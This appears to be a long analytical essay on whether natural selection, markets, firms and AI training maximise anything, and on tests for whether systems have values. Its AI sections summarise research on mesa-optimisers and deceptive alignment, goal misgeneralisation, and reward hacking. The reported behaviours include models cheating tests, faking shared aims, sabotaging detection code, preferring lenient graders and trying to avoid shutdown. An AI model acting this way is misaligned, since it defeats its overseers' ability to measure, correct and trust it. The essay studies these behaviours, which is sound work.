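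Biologists still disagree about whether the partial result is worth having. Gardner (2017) argues in *The purpose of adaptation* that it is, because it isolates the part of evolution that produces adaptation. He also suggests that a different quantity is maximised, the fitness of the individual organism given what the others do. In a population of defectors, an animal that switched to cooperating would leave no young instead of one, so each is doing as well as it can.

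Selection can favour a trait that leaves its owner with fewer offspring if the trait helps the owner's relatives have enough more. Gardner therefore says that organisms look as if their purpose were to maximise inclusive fitness. Inclusive fitness counts an organism's own offspring, excluding the effects of other individuals on that number, and adds the organism's effects on the offspring of others, weighted by how closely related they are. If an animal gives up one offspring so that a full sister can have three more, its inclusive fitness rises by 3 × ½ − 1 = 0.5.

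The biologist Alan Grafen tried to justify this way of thinking mathematically. In his "formal Darwinism" project, he models each organism as if it were choosing the best trait available to it, and proves links between this model and changes in gene frequency. For example, if every organism already has the best available trait, gene frequencies stay the same and no available mutation can spread. If organisms differ in how well they do, genes associated with success become more common. *Defining fitness in an uncertain world* extends such results to environments that change at random, for any number of genes and any mating system.

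The philosopher Samir Okasha, writing with Cédric Paternotte in 2014, objected that Grafen's links hold even where genetic constraints prevent organisms from adapting well, so the links can't show that selection will produce well-adapted organisms. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), Okasha added that it makes sense to treat an organism as an agent only if its parts work towards the same goal, which they don't always do. In most species only mothers pass on the genes in mitochondria, the cell's energy suppliers, so these genes gain nothing from male reproduction, and in some plants they stop pollen production. *Defining fitness in an uncertain world* rules out this kind of conflict by assuming that all the genes follow the same rules of inheritance. *The inclusive fitness controversy* also gives reasons to doubt that organisms come close to maximising inclusive fitness, since steady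 improvement depends on a stable environment, the strength of chance effects and the genetics of the trait.

Even when selection maximises something, what it maximises depends on how the population grows, as *The Importance of Population Growth and Regulation in Human Life History Evolution* explains. Suppose one type has two young at age one, another has three at age two, and both die after breeding. With unlimited space, the early breeders win because they double every year, while the late breeders multiply by only 1.73. If crowding kills the same proportion of all newborns and keeps the population steady, the late breeders win because they have more young over a lifetime.

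Selection sometimes maximises nothing. Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively reported in 1996 that male side-blotched lizards in California compete as in rock-paper-scissors. Aggressive orange-throated males outcompete blue-throated ones, yellow-throated males sneak past the orange ones to mate, and blue-throated males guard their mates against the yellow ones. Each type spreads when the type it beats is common, so their shares of the population rise and fall in a cycle. No quantity that depends only on these shares can always increase, because it must return to the same value whenever the population returns to the same mixture.

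### Markets

According to the first welfare theorem, idealised trade ends in a Pareto optimal outcome, where nobody can gain unless someone else loses. The theorem applies to a competitive equilibrium, in which prices balance supply and demand and nobody is big enough to influence them. It also assumes that people can trade everything they care about and always want more of something.

The proof is short if we consider only the exchange of existing goods. Suppose another distribution would make Ruth better off and nobody worse off. Ruth's new goods must cost more than she can afford, or she would have bought them already. Everyone else's must cost at least as much as they spend now, or they could have done better too. The new distribution would therefore cost more in total than the old one, which is impossible because it consists of the same goods at the same prices. The argument fails if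 people care about something that has no price, such as the smoke from a neighbour's factory.

Pareto optimality is also a weak standard, since it is Pareto optimal for Ruth to own everything. In 1960 the economist Takashi Negishi proved, more specifically, that a competitive equilibrium maximises a weighted sum of everyone's utilities (numbers that represent how well off they are), provided that extra goods matter less to people the more they have. The less difference an extra dollar makes to someone, the larger their weight. If each doubling of a person's consumption adds the same amount to their utility, which is called logarithmic utility, the weights are proportional to wealth.

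Suppose Ruth has $1,000, Paul has $100, and they spend it all on 110 kg of food at $10 a kilo. Ruth gets 100 kg and Paul gets 10. Moving a kilo from her to him would lower her utility by 0.010 and raise his by 0.095, so if both count equally, the market has not maximised the sum of their utilities. An equal split of 55 kg each would. But if Ruth's utility is given ten times the weight of Paul's, moving the kilo lowers the weighted sum by 0.101 and raises it by only 0.095, and the market's distribution maximises that sum. The market in effect weights each person's utility by their wealth, so someone with nothing to spend or sell has a weight of zero.

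These weights depend on who owns what, so they aren't a goal the market has independently of its participants. If a tax moved $450 from Ruth to Paul, the two would count equally, and the same market would maximise a different sum. Economists can calculate the weights only once they know the equilibrium.

Selection among firms is a separate process, and it favours profitability rather than productivity. Imagine two bakeries that each spend $250 on flour, wages and rent. One bakes 120 loaves and sells them for $2 each. The other bakes only 100, but its customers like the bread or the location enough to pay $3. The more productive bakery takes in $240 and eventually closes, while the other takes in $300 and survives.

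In 2008, Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and Chad Syverson used data on American plants that made nearly uniform products, such as ready-mixed concrete, ice and petrol. Researchers who have only revenue data can't distinguish an efficient plant from one whose customers will pay more. These data also included quantities, so they could separate how much a plant produced with its inputs from the price it received. More productive plants tended to charge less. Productivity helped plants survive, but demand for their products mattered more.

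Selection by profit doesn't necessarily raise average profits, either. When a product is very profitable, other firms copy it, and the price falls until the firms selling it earn no more than they could elsewhere. Customers may gain a great deal from the lower price, though no firm set out to reduce its own profits.

### AI training

AI training seems to be the easiest case in which to identify what is optimised, because developers write down the loss or reward. Gradient descent lowers the loss under suitable conditions. In Flint's example, the loss has a single valley, and a computer running gradient descent is certain to reach the bottom given enough time. The losses of large neural networks have more complicated shapes, and developers often stop training while the loss is still falling.

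Frank compares gradient descent with Fisher's theorem because both calculate the effect of each change as if everything else stayed the same. This can go wrong in training too. Suppose the loss is (*x* + *y* − 2)², and both parameters start at 0. The loss starts at 4, with a slope of −4 in each direction. With a learning rate of 0.5, both parameters move to 2. Either move alone would have reduced the loss to 0, but together they leave it at 4. With a higher learning rate, the loss would increase. Small steps avoid the problem here, much as Fisher's partial change equals the total change when fitness stays fixed.

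Even if training minimises the loss perfectly, the result depends on the data. If 70% of the relevant texts have "colour" and 30% have "color", a model minimises its loss by giving the two spellings those probabilities. If developers remove half of the texts with "colour", the best probabilities become about 54% and 46%, although the loss formula is the same. Developers make many such changes to the data when they filter out spam, remove duplicates or add more computer code.

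Training also has several stages, and later ones don't fully erase the effects of earlier ones. After a model learns to predict text, developers often reward answers that people like and subtract a penalty for moving away from the earlier model. Suppose the earlier model gives a polite answer 20% of the time and a blunt one 80% of the time, and a polite answer earns a reward of 1 and a blunt one 0. The ideal new model's probability of being polite is the old probability times *e*^(1/*β*), where *β* is the strength of the penalty, rescaled so that the two probabilities sum to 1, as in the replicator equation. With *β* = 1, it is polite about 40% of the time, and with *β* = 0.5, about 65%. Without the penalty, it would always be polite.

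A company may also train several models, compare their test scores, costs and behaviour, and release one. Picking the best of eight adds 3 bits of selection on Yudkowsky's measure, using a ranking that may not appear in any loss or reward. The version people like also influences what they try next. What training optimises therefore depends on the written formulas, the data and these choices, and it can change from one release to the next, so no single number has to increase throughout.

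The quantities that each system might maximise hold under different conditions:

| System | Candidate maximand | Conditions under which it holds | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection, whole population | Average fitness | Each type has a fixed fitness and exact copies as offspring | Prisoner's dilemmas, harmful mutations, a worsening environment |
| Natural selection, single organism | Inclusive fitness, approximately | A stable environment, suitable genetic variation, genes with the same rules of inheritance | Genetic constraints, strong chance effects, conflict between genes |
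| Trade | Sum of utilities, weighted by wealth if utility is logarithmic | Competitive equilibrium, with a price for everything people care about | Pollution, monopoly; the weights change with ownership |
| Selection among firms | Productivity | Firms face the same prices and demand | Firms that survive because customers will pay them more |
| AI training, one stage | Low loss or high reward on the data used | A fixed formula and fixed data, with small enough steps | Steps that are too large, getting stuck, stopping early |
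| AI training, all stages and releases | No single written quantity | Only if every stage and every human choice used the same criterion | Changes in data, rewards or the developers' preferences |

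## Whether organisms, firms and trained models inherit the goal they were selected by

Even when a process reliably raises some quantity, its products may pursue something else. A hare can't predict how many descendants it will have. It eats clover and runs from foxes because, in the past, hares that did so left more young than hares that didn't.

### Cues that stand in for the outcome

The psychologist Donald Campbell called such internal stand-ins vicarious selectors. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, gives the example of an animal that bites into a bitter berry. Natural selection could eliminate animals that eat poisonous berries, but the bitter taste makes the animal spit the berry out before the poison kills it. Taste therefore selects among the animal's actions, much as natural selection would select among animals.

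These selectors build on one another. Pain makes an animal pull back from a thorn, and an animal that can picture the pain will avoid the thorn bush on sight. Campbell described the arrangement as a nested hierarchy, and a selector within it can itself vary, according to the summary in the online reference work Principia Cybernetica Web. Any of these selectors can mislead an animal, as when poisonous fruit tastes sweet. Heylighen expects natural selection to weed out animals that make such mistakes systematically, but this takes generations and happens only if the mistakes leave them with fewer offspring.

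The essayist Gwern extends this idea to firms and AI in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*. In his account, a slow outer process tests the result that matters, such as death or bankruptcy. It shapes a fast inner process, which learns from more frequent but possibly misleading signals. The outer test provides too little information to replace the inner process. A company that learned only whether it had gone bankrupt would get one yes or no for millions of decisions, and couldn't tell whether its accountant or its location had ruined it.

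Pain is a puzzle for this account, because a painless warning would carry the same information. Gwern describes attempts to build such a warning for people with leprosy or diabetes who had lost feeling in their hands and feet. Gloves and socks with sensors warned them of heat and pressure, but the patients ignored the warnings when stopping was inconvenient. When the designers added electric shocks, patients switched the system off, did the dangerous thing and switched it back on. Gwern concludes that pain has to hurt, and that people must be unable to turn it off, because their plans are too unreliable to go unchecked.

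He therefore counts the painfulness of pain as part of the outer test. That seems right for a person's plans, but the same thing can be the standard at one level and a proxy at the next. Pain is a proxy for reproductive success, and chronic pain shows that it can misfire.

### Firms that survive without maximising profit

People in a firm work towards measures such as the number of daily users, and the firm may eventually go bankrupt if those measures have nothing to do with profit. There are three arguments against inferring from this that competition will leave only firms that maximise money.

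Maximising profit is hard because a firm rarely knows how many customers it would have at other prices. It would need to know this to follow the textbook method, which is to set the price at which selling one more unit would add as much to its costs as to its revenue. Most firms add a markup to their costs instead. Suppose a loaf costs a bakery $2 to make, and the bakery would sell 60 loaves a day at $3 or 40 at $4. A baker who always adds 50% charges $3 and earns $60 a day before rent, when she could earn $80 by charging $4.

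She can still stay in business if her rent is $50, because competition removes firms that lose money, not those that could have made more. Whole industries survive on little profit. Between 1945 and the end of the century, the world's airlines made a total net profit of about $36 billion, or 0.8% of revenue, and they lost $49 billion over the next decade.

Which traits succeed also depends on what others want. Peahens' preferences made a long, cumbersome tail an advantage for peacocks, and if customers will pay extra for bread from a considerate employer, being considerate becomes profitable. When buyers want different things, a market can support many kinds of firm, none of which has to value money above all else.

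These points don't all protect firms equally well. If the baker's rent rises to $70, her markup ruins her, so a firm can be less than perfectly profitable only while competition leaves some slack. The freedom that comes from demand belongs to the customers rather than the firm, and customers with more money have more of it.

Gwern suggests that there has been so much slack because firms vary and go bankrupt but can't reproduce themselves. A new division may lack whatever made its parent successful, and good management practices don't regularly spread from one industry to take over the rest. He thinks the average company is little more efficient than one of fifty years ago, apart from its newer technology. Software, however, can be copied exactly, so a business that consisted mostly of software might lose this slack.

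### Why food and status become ends

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, ask why people want anything besides descendants. They model evolution as a designer choosing what an agent will want. If the agent understood the causes and probabilities in its world perfectly, the designer would do best to make it want only to have as many descendants as possible. An agent with poorer information does better if it also values some actions for their own sake.

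One of their examples can be retold about food. A forager has to decide whether to go after a meal. Surviving to reproduce is worth 1 to her. She can judge exactly how likely she is to survive if she goes, and this chance varies from day to day, with any value from 0 to 100% equally likely. If she stays hungry, her chance is always one third, but she doesn't know this, and her guess is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. If she picks whichever option looks safer, she survives half the time.

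Samuelson and Swinkels show that she does best if she also values eating for itself, a third as much as she values survival. She then goes for food even when her chance of survival looks up to 33 percentage points lower than if she stayed hungry, and she survives 52.5% of the time. The taste for food makes up for her poor sense of how dangerous hunger is. With perfect information and no such taste, she would survive 55.6% of the time.

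Their general result says that the best value for an action makes the agent indifferent exactly when a perfectly informed judge of the same signals would be. In symbols, let *δ* be the agent's estimate of how much accepting an option raises the chance of success, and Δ the true amount. If accepting has a value *y* of its own, the agent accepts when *y* + *δ* is above zero, and the best *y* satisfies

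E(Δ | *δ* = −*y*) = 0.

In the forager's case the expected value of Δ is 1/6 + *δ*/2, which is zero at *δ* = −1/3, so *y* is 1/3. The formula concerns close decisions, because a small push changes nothing when the choice is already clear. An action can therefore be vital without needing any value of its own. An animal that likes sex and knows what leads to it doesn't need to enjoy courtship. But where the agent's own information is nearly useless, the push should be overwhelming, like the urge to cough after swallowing water the wrong way.

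Samuelson and Swinkels argue that evolution can give people a taste for carrots more easily than knowledge of vitamin A and its effects on the body. Small mutations can easily make some people like carrots a little more than others do, and the people whose liking works out best will leave more descendants. Building the knowledge into the brain would take vastly more trial and error. People also can't learn in time from their own experience which foods produce healthy children, because they have too few children to find out.

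The resulting values don't have to rank outcomes consistently. People put cashews away before dinner because they would rather not have them within reach, but if the cashews are within reach, they would rather eat them than resist. Samuelson and Swinkels think such preferences may be useful. A hunter may know a lot about the dangers of today's hunt but very little about next year's famine, so it would help if he trusted his own judgement about whether to go hunting but found it hard to refuse meat already in front of him. If values are a stable ranking of outcomes, people only partly have values about food.

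Rayo and Becker's *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (2007) gives a similar explanation of why people compare themselves with their neighbours. In its model (set out in detail in a 2005 draft), happiness is an imperfect instrument for comparing options. It has a highest and a lowest reading, and it can't register very small differences. Suppose readings run from 0 to 100, and a forager can't feel a difference of less than 2 points. If the scale is spread evenly over 0 to 100 kg of fruit, she can't tell a route that yields 10 kg from one that yields 11. If it covers only 5 to 15 kg, the better route scores 10 points more.

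The best happiness scale is therefore steep around what is currently achievable and flat elsewhere. In the extreme case that Rayo and Becker derive, happiness jumps from its minimum to its maximum at a single reference point. That point has to move when conditions change. It rises with a forager's past harvests, which show what she can expect, so she gets used to success. It also rises with her neighbours' harvests, which show how good the season is, so bringing home 10 kg pleases her when they bring home 8 and disappoints her when they bring home 12. Rank itself may well have brought mates or allies, but caring about relative success would have been useful even without them.

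Both models assume that evolution reached the best design available, and they describe that design. They show that a creature selected for leaving descendants could leave more of them by wanting food and success for their own sake. They don't show that actual human tastes are the right strength, and Rayo and Becker say their approach concerns the conditions of ancestral hunter-gatherers.

The taste for food that helped the forager can later harm her. Suppose she learns that her chance of surviving hungry is exactly one third, but she keeps the taste. She now goes after every meal, however dangerous, because the taste is just enough to outweigh that chance. The taste used to make up for her ignorance, but now it makes her take too many risks, and her survival rate drops from 52.5% back to 50%.

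### The dispute over contraception

People who argue from evolution to AI usually rely on a larger version of this problem. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that humans are the first animals to have worked out what selection favours, and could try to have as many descendants as possible, but use contraception instead. The argument is that if selection over the whole history of life didn't make even the most intelligent animals care about the criterion they were selected by, training an AI by some criterion won't make the AI care about it either.

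Some critics reply that fitness only measures how strongly selection favours a trait and was never a target. The favoured traits change with the environment. When soot blackened the trees of industrial England, dark peppered moths became common because birds overlooked them, and pale moths recovered once the air was cleaner. In humans, selection favoured those who liked sex, wanted children and were ready to look after them. People still have these traits, so on this view they are still pursuing what selection shaped them to pursue. People also limited their families long before modern contraception, including by infanticide. Foragers, for whom small children are a burden, have tended to have fewer of them than farmers, who can put children to work.

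This is a good description of human motives, but it supports much of the original argument. On both accounts, people have a collection of tastes and no general aim of leaving descendants. The criterion for selection also stayed the same when the soot cleared and a different colour of moth did better. Moths that left more young became more common in both periods, just as the best move in chess changes during a game while the aim is still to win.

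The reply changes what we should expect of AI. A model would keep pursuing whatever training had strengthened, which is reassuring if that was what its developers wanted. Critics add that a developer can hold the criterion steady, for instance by always rewarding correct labels for pictures. That works for a narrow task, but a general-purpose model earns reward for code in one task and for conversation in another, so here too one formula can strengthen many different habits.

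Another reply, *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, looks at the outcome rather than the motives. It measures success by the number of copies of human genes, and scores humans more than 10,000 times higher than a typical species of great ape. The post argues that if intelligence usually cut the link between behaviour and reproduction, we should find the ruins of earlier civilisations whose builders died out because they had too few children.

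Several commenters objected that selection favours genes that become relatively more common, whether or not the total population grows. One imagined a gene that slightly helps its carriers but harms the whole species a little with every copy. Like defection in the prisoner's dilemma, the gene would take over even as the average number of young fell, so the commenters are right that selection doesn't act to increase the head count. The post's author answered that selection among larger groups would work against such a gene, and the commenter replied that selection within a species is far more powerful. Another commenter observed that people with the most freedom to choose their family size tend to choose small families.

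The post does show that something produced by selection can ignore the selection criterion and still score high on it, at least for some thousands of years. Anyone who claims that a mismatch must lead straight to disaster has to explain this case. But it is only one case, and the absence of ruins doesn't add others, because no other species is known to have reached the stage at which it could have failed. The post also predicts that selection will correct any decline, because people who consciously want many children will have more of them. That may be true of genes, but the correction would take many generations.

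A different objection is that evolution had far less control over people than developers have over a model. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope stresses that evolution shaped the genome, while people acquire most of their abilities by learning during their lives. Selection couldn't inspect a person's thoughts and adjust them, whereas training directly changes the parameters that produce a model's behaviour. Developers can also test a model on an unfamiliar case and retrain it if they don't like the result, but evolution couldn't test how early humans would respond to condoms.

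This reply weakens the analogy more than the other two do, but it doesn't establish the opposite conclusion. Developers can reward only what they or their software can check, and a model in use may face situations that nobody thought to test. Experiments on models can directly examine how far developers' extra control extends to a model's goals.

### What models learn from reward

Some AI training has two levels by design. Gwern describes how DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained 30 agents to play capture the flag in a shooting game in 2018. Within each game, an agent learned from the points it earned for events such as taking a flag. Between games, the researchers replaced agents that won less often with altered copies of agents that won more, and varied how many points each kind of event earned. An agent could collect plenty of points and still help its team lose, and selecting for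 wins removed point schemes that encouraged this.

People usually write the reward themselves, and any inner goal has to form inside the model. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, published in 2019 by Evan Hubinger and four colleagues, introduced the standard terms for this possibility. Training is the base optimiser, and the loss or reward is its base objective. If the trained model searches through possible plans and ranks them by some standard, it is a mesa-optimiser, and its standard is a mesa-objective. The two objectives can agree on every training task and differ elsewhere. The paper also described a more troubling case, in which a model understands that it is in training and behaves well to avoid being changed. At the time this was speculation about future systems.

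Experiments soon showed that simple agents can learn a different goal from the intended one. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent often ran past it to the end. Reaching the coin and reaching the end had earned the same reward during training, so training did not favor either goal.

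Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) questions the common assumption that agents trained by reinforcement learning want reward. A calculation by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, which Gwern quotes, helps to show why. A network learning the table-tennis game Pong plays 100 games of 200 moves each and wins 12. The algorithm then makes all 2,400 moves from the winning games more likely and the other 17,600 less likely. Some good moves occur in lost games, but over thousands of games good returns of the ball occur more often in wins, so they become more common. The reward determines how the algorithm changes the network, but the network's only input is the screen, and nothing in the procedure requires it to have any idea of reward, let alone to want it.

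Heylighen likewise regards reinforcement learning as vicarious selection, though he doubts that language models have goals of their own. Turner's point means that we can't infer a model's goal from the reward formula, but it doesn't rule out that some models will pursue reward. Language models are trained on text about training, tests and graders, and a model that can reason about its score could learn to aim for it.

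*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025 by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, tests what such a model learns from cheating. Reward hacking means getting a high reward without doing the task as intended. The researchers took a model that had learned to predict text and told it about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either through specially written documents or in its instructions. One trick makes a program stop early and report success before the tests have run. The researchers then trained the model on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training that were open to these tricks.

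The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same time, it began to do worse on tests of quite different behaviour, although the training had never rewarded it for behaving that way. It reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with imaginary criminals, and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to help write software for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases. Further training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation, but not in tasks where it acted as an agent.

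The researchers could largely prevent this by changing what they told the model during training. When its instructions said that cheating was acceptable in this setting, the model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but the other bad behaviour fell by 75 to 90%, even though the tasks, reward and tricks were the same. Most likely, the model had learned from human writing that people who cheat against instructions also tend to deceive and sabotage, and permission removed that association. What a model learns from a reward therefore depends partly on what the rewarded act means in context, which no reward formula includes. The researchers had supplied the tricks and chosen tasks where they would work, so the percentages are little guide to how often ordinary training has this effect.

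*School of Reward Hacks*, by Mia Taylor and colleagues (2025), found something closer to a general desire for high scores. They collected over a thousand examples of an assistant exploiting the way someone graded a harmless task, for instance by stuffing an answer with the words the grader was looking for, and trained models to imitate them. After this training, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 exploited new kinds of grading. It preferred graders who knew less when given a choice, and when allowed to write its own reward function, it chose one that gave it the highest reward. It also sometimes tried to avoid being shut down, though none of the examples involved shutdown. The models learned the tricks by copying finished examples, not by discovering them through reward, so the study shows that a model can generalise from cheating to caring about its score, but it doesn't show that reward alone would teach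 a model to do so.

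## Tests for whether a system has values

A model that picks lenient graders and writes itself a generous reward function behaves as though it cares about its score. To decide whether it does, we need a test that we could also apply to systems that nobody suspects of caring about anything. Philosophers and scientists have proposed at least four: whether talking about goals helps us predict the system, whether it would act differently if its actions had different effects, whether its parts serve one purpose, and whether it has something to lose.

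### Prediction

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we may say a system has goals when saying so helps us predict what it will do. He called this the intentional stance, in his 1987 book of that name. Someone playing against a chess program can't follow its calculations, but she can predict many of its moves by assuming that it wants to win. Dennett contrasted such cases with a lectern. Saying that a lectern wants to stay where it is doesn't help us predict anything, because we already know it will stay there.

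MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a numerical measure. They start with a possible goal and work out how something pursuing that goal would behave at each level of competence, assuming as little else as possible. They then find the level that best predicts the actual behaviour and compare that prediction with a random guess.

Suppose a mouse stands between two squares, one of which contains cheese, and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction gives that move a probability of 0.8, and the average logarithm of the probability it assigns to the mouse's moves is −0.50. Guessing at random gives −0.69. The mouse's score for pursuing cheese is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that always turns right scores 0. A mouse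 that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident.

A system's score for pursuing a goal depends on how hard the goal is to reach, because reaching a goal is weaker evidence of pursuing it when many routes lead there. MacDermott and colleagues simulated an agent crossing a small grid beside a cliff. When they enlarged the area that counted as the goal, the agent's score for pursuing it fell.

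The score also depends on which outcomes we look at. Anything that always acts the same way in the same circumstances gets the highest score for the goal of performing exactly those actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that scoring a language model on the text it produces would tell us little. A low score can also mislead, since the system may be pursuing something we didn't think to measure.

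### Adaptation

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their policy (their rule for choosing actions) if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A firm, for example, would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The paper uses the example of a rock to explain why a good match between behaviour and goal is not enough. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe behaves as if it wanted to stop the water, but it would stay the same size if someone fitted a wider pipe.

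Another example puts a mouse on ice, in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, and lands in the square it chose 75% of the time but slips the other way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so choosing right gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1). A mouse that has time to learn will choose left instead if the experimenters usually put the cheese on the left, or if they change the ice so that the mouse usually slips.

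To tell whether an outcome is a goal or only a means, we cut off everything that follows from it and check whether the system still responds to it. If getting the cheese no longer depended on where the mouse ended up, the mouse would have no reason to care about the ice, so its position is only a means.

Contraception is a cut of this kind, because it separates sex from having children. People still want sex, so by this test sex is a goal for them. Natural selection responds differently, because genes can no longer spread by strengthening the desire for sex once sex stops producing children.

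A thermostat on its own fails the test, because it would keep switching the heater on in a cold room even if someone had rewired the heater to cool the room. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning, where the training process adapts but the trained policy generally doesn't, because nothing changes it after training.

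Language-model agents fit this less neatly. Their parameters also stay fixed in use, but they can adapt to changes they read about. A competent agent will switch to a different command if someone tells it that the one it used to copy files now deletes them. Kenton and colleagues point out that it is easy to tell people about such changes in words. This is now true of these agents too, at least for changes they can understand.

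### One purpose or many

Okasha's condition for treating an organism as an agent, which he calls unity of purpose, can also be applied to groups of people. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit describe what a group needs to meet this condition in *Group Agency* (2011). A group is an agent if it has a view of how things are, aims for how they should be, and the ability to act on both. The difficulty for a group is keeping its views consistent.

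Suppose three directors agree that their firm should open a second factory if and only if demand is high enough and a loan is affordable.

| | Demand is high enough | A loan is affordable | Open the factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Ben** | Yes | No | No |
| **Cleo** | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent, but the majority accepts both reasons for opening the factory and refuses to open it. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting rule can guarantee consistent results if it accepts any consistent opinions the members may hold, gives every member equal influence and treats every question alike. To stay consistent, the board could vote only on the two reasons and let the decision follow, but it would then open a factory that two of its three directors oppose. List and Pettit conclude that a group which keeps its views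 consistent in this way has views of its own, which we can't infer from its members' views one question at a time.

A firm can pass a test for values that the market around it fails, because a firm has a board, a budget and managers who can notice when the sales team is promising more than the factory can make, and act. In a market, nobody has to reconcile Ruth's liking for coffee with Paul's for tea, because both can buy what they want. If money moves from Ruth to Paul, the market supplies more tea, though neither has changed their mind. A firm's aims can also change when someone buys it, but until then its staff can be held to them.

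The number of agents we find also depends on how detailed our description is. In a common training method, one component chooses actions and another estimates how good they are. Kenton and colleagues identify two agents with different objectives in this arrangement, but a coarser description of the same system contains only one. We could likewise describe a firm as a single agent or as many employees, each concerned with their own pay. The single-agent description works to the extent that the firm ties employees' decisions to a common result.

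### Something to lose

Heylighen's condition for having values is that a system must constantly produce and repair its own parts or die. This does not depend on how well the system pursues its goals. In his view, values began with living things, and something is good or bad for an organism depending on whether it helps or threatens the organism's survival. A thirsty animal will travel a long way to find water, whereas a river that dries up does nothing to refill itself.

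Language models have no such need. If the power failed, a model would stop, and the staff of the data centre would have to restore it. Heylighen therefore credits models with "acquired preferences", which they learn from human text and feedback, but not with "inherent values". He argues that a robot body wouldn't be enough to change this, because it consists mostly of hard, inert material that, unlike flesh, doesn't depend on a constant flow of resources. He allows that something other than a biological organism might one day have inherent values.

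He also defines values as systematic preferences, which could include a model's acquired preferences. His condition concerns where values come from and whom they serve. People sometimes die for a cause, so even a living creature's values can conflict with its survival. A model doesn't need a metabolism to resist being switched off, since some of the models that learned to exploit graders tried to avoid shutdown.

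Heylighen holds that a system needs a drive, as well as something to lose, to have values. The agents in Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market could go bankrupt but did nothing to avoid it, so they would not pass this test. Heylighen warns that AI agents could acquire a drive if they were selected for their ability to grow and copy themselves independently, and that they might then compete with people for electricity.

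### Five systems compared

| | Prediction | Adaptation | Unity | Something to lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Natural selection** | Partly: well for many single traits, badly for average fitness | Yes, over generations | No | No |
| **Market** | Partly: well for prices, badly for an overall goal | Yes, through its traders | No | No |
| **Firm** | Usually | Yes, once managers learn of the change | Partly, if it can settle conflicts | Yes, it can go bankrupt |
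| **Person** | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| **AI agent** | Often, within a task | Often, if it can read about the change or observe it | Partly: its conduct varies with the setting | No, according to Heylighen |

Dennett was willing to take the intentional stance towards natural selection, because biologists often get the right answer by asking what a trait is for. The stance fails if we assume that selection's goal is a thriving population, since defectors can take over and leave every member with fewer offspring. Okasha is more doubtful about treating selection as an agent than about treating organisms that way.

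Markets have a similar problem. We can predict how a market of Kelly bettors will revise its price by treating it as a single person learning from evidence. But we can't predict a market's equilibrium from the weighted sum of utilities it maximises, because we must already know the equilibrium to work out the weights.

People don't pass every test perfectly. Heylighen thinks conflicting values help them, because a concern that loses out in one situation, such as fear, can take over in another, such as when a twig cracks. An AI agent may be less unified than a person. The model that Anthropic's researchers trained on tasks where it could cheat later behaved well in conversation but not when it acted as an agent.

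If values are a stable ranking of outcomes, the first three tests bear on them directly. For AI models, the results depend on experiments.

### Asking models to choose

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for a stable ranking of outcomes by making 23 language models choose between pairs of them. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked which of two the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question repeatedly and in both orders, so a model that always answered "A" would appear indifferent between the two outcomes.

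They then tried to explain all of a model's choices by giving each outcome a utility. Because models don't always answer the same way, each utility is a bell curve with a mean *μ* and a variance *σ*². The predicted probability that the model prefers *x* to *y* is

Φ((*μₓ* − *μᵧ*) ÷ √(*σₓ*² + *σᵧ*²)),

where Φ turns a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If the means are 1 and 0.4 and the variances add up to 1, the model should choose *x* about 73% of the time. If no set of utilities predicts the choices well, the model has no consistent ranking.

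The fit improved with the size and ability of the models. Larger models were also less likely to prefer outcome A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random answers would produce such a cycle a quarter of the time, but the largest models did so less than 1% of the time. Larger models' utilities for gambles were also closer to the probability-weighted average utility of the possible results.

Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. A simple calculation on the models' internal activity could predict the utilities, more accurately in larger models. This shows that a model contains information about the ranking, but not that it uses that information to decide.

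Some of the rankings were disturbing. By varying the number of lives at stake, the researchers estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. It also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models rated futures in which their preferences had been reversed less favourably, though Mazeika and colleagues say this doesn't show that current models resist such changes.

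### Answers that depend on the question

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, used GPT-4o to repeat the comparison of lives from different countries, but let it rate its preference on a scale. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, the model favoured some countries over others, much as Mazeika and colleagues had found. When the researchers added a neutral midpoint, it chose that midpoint for every pair of countries.

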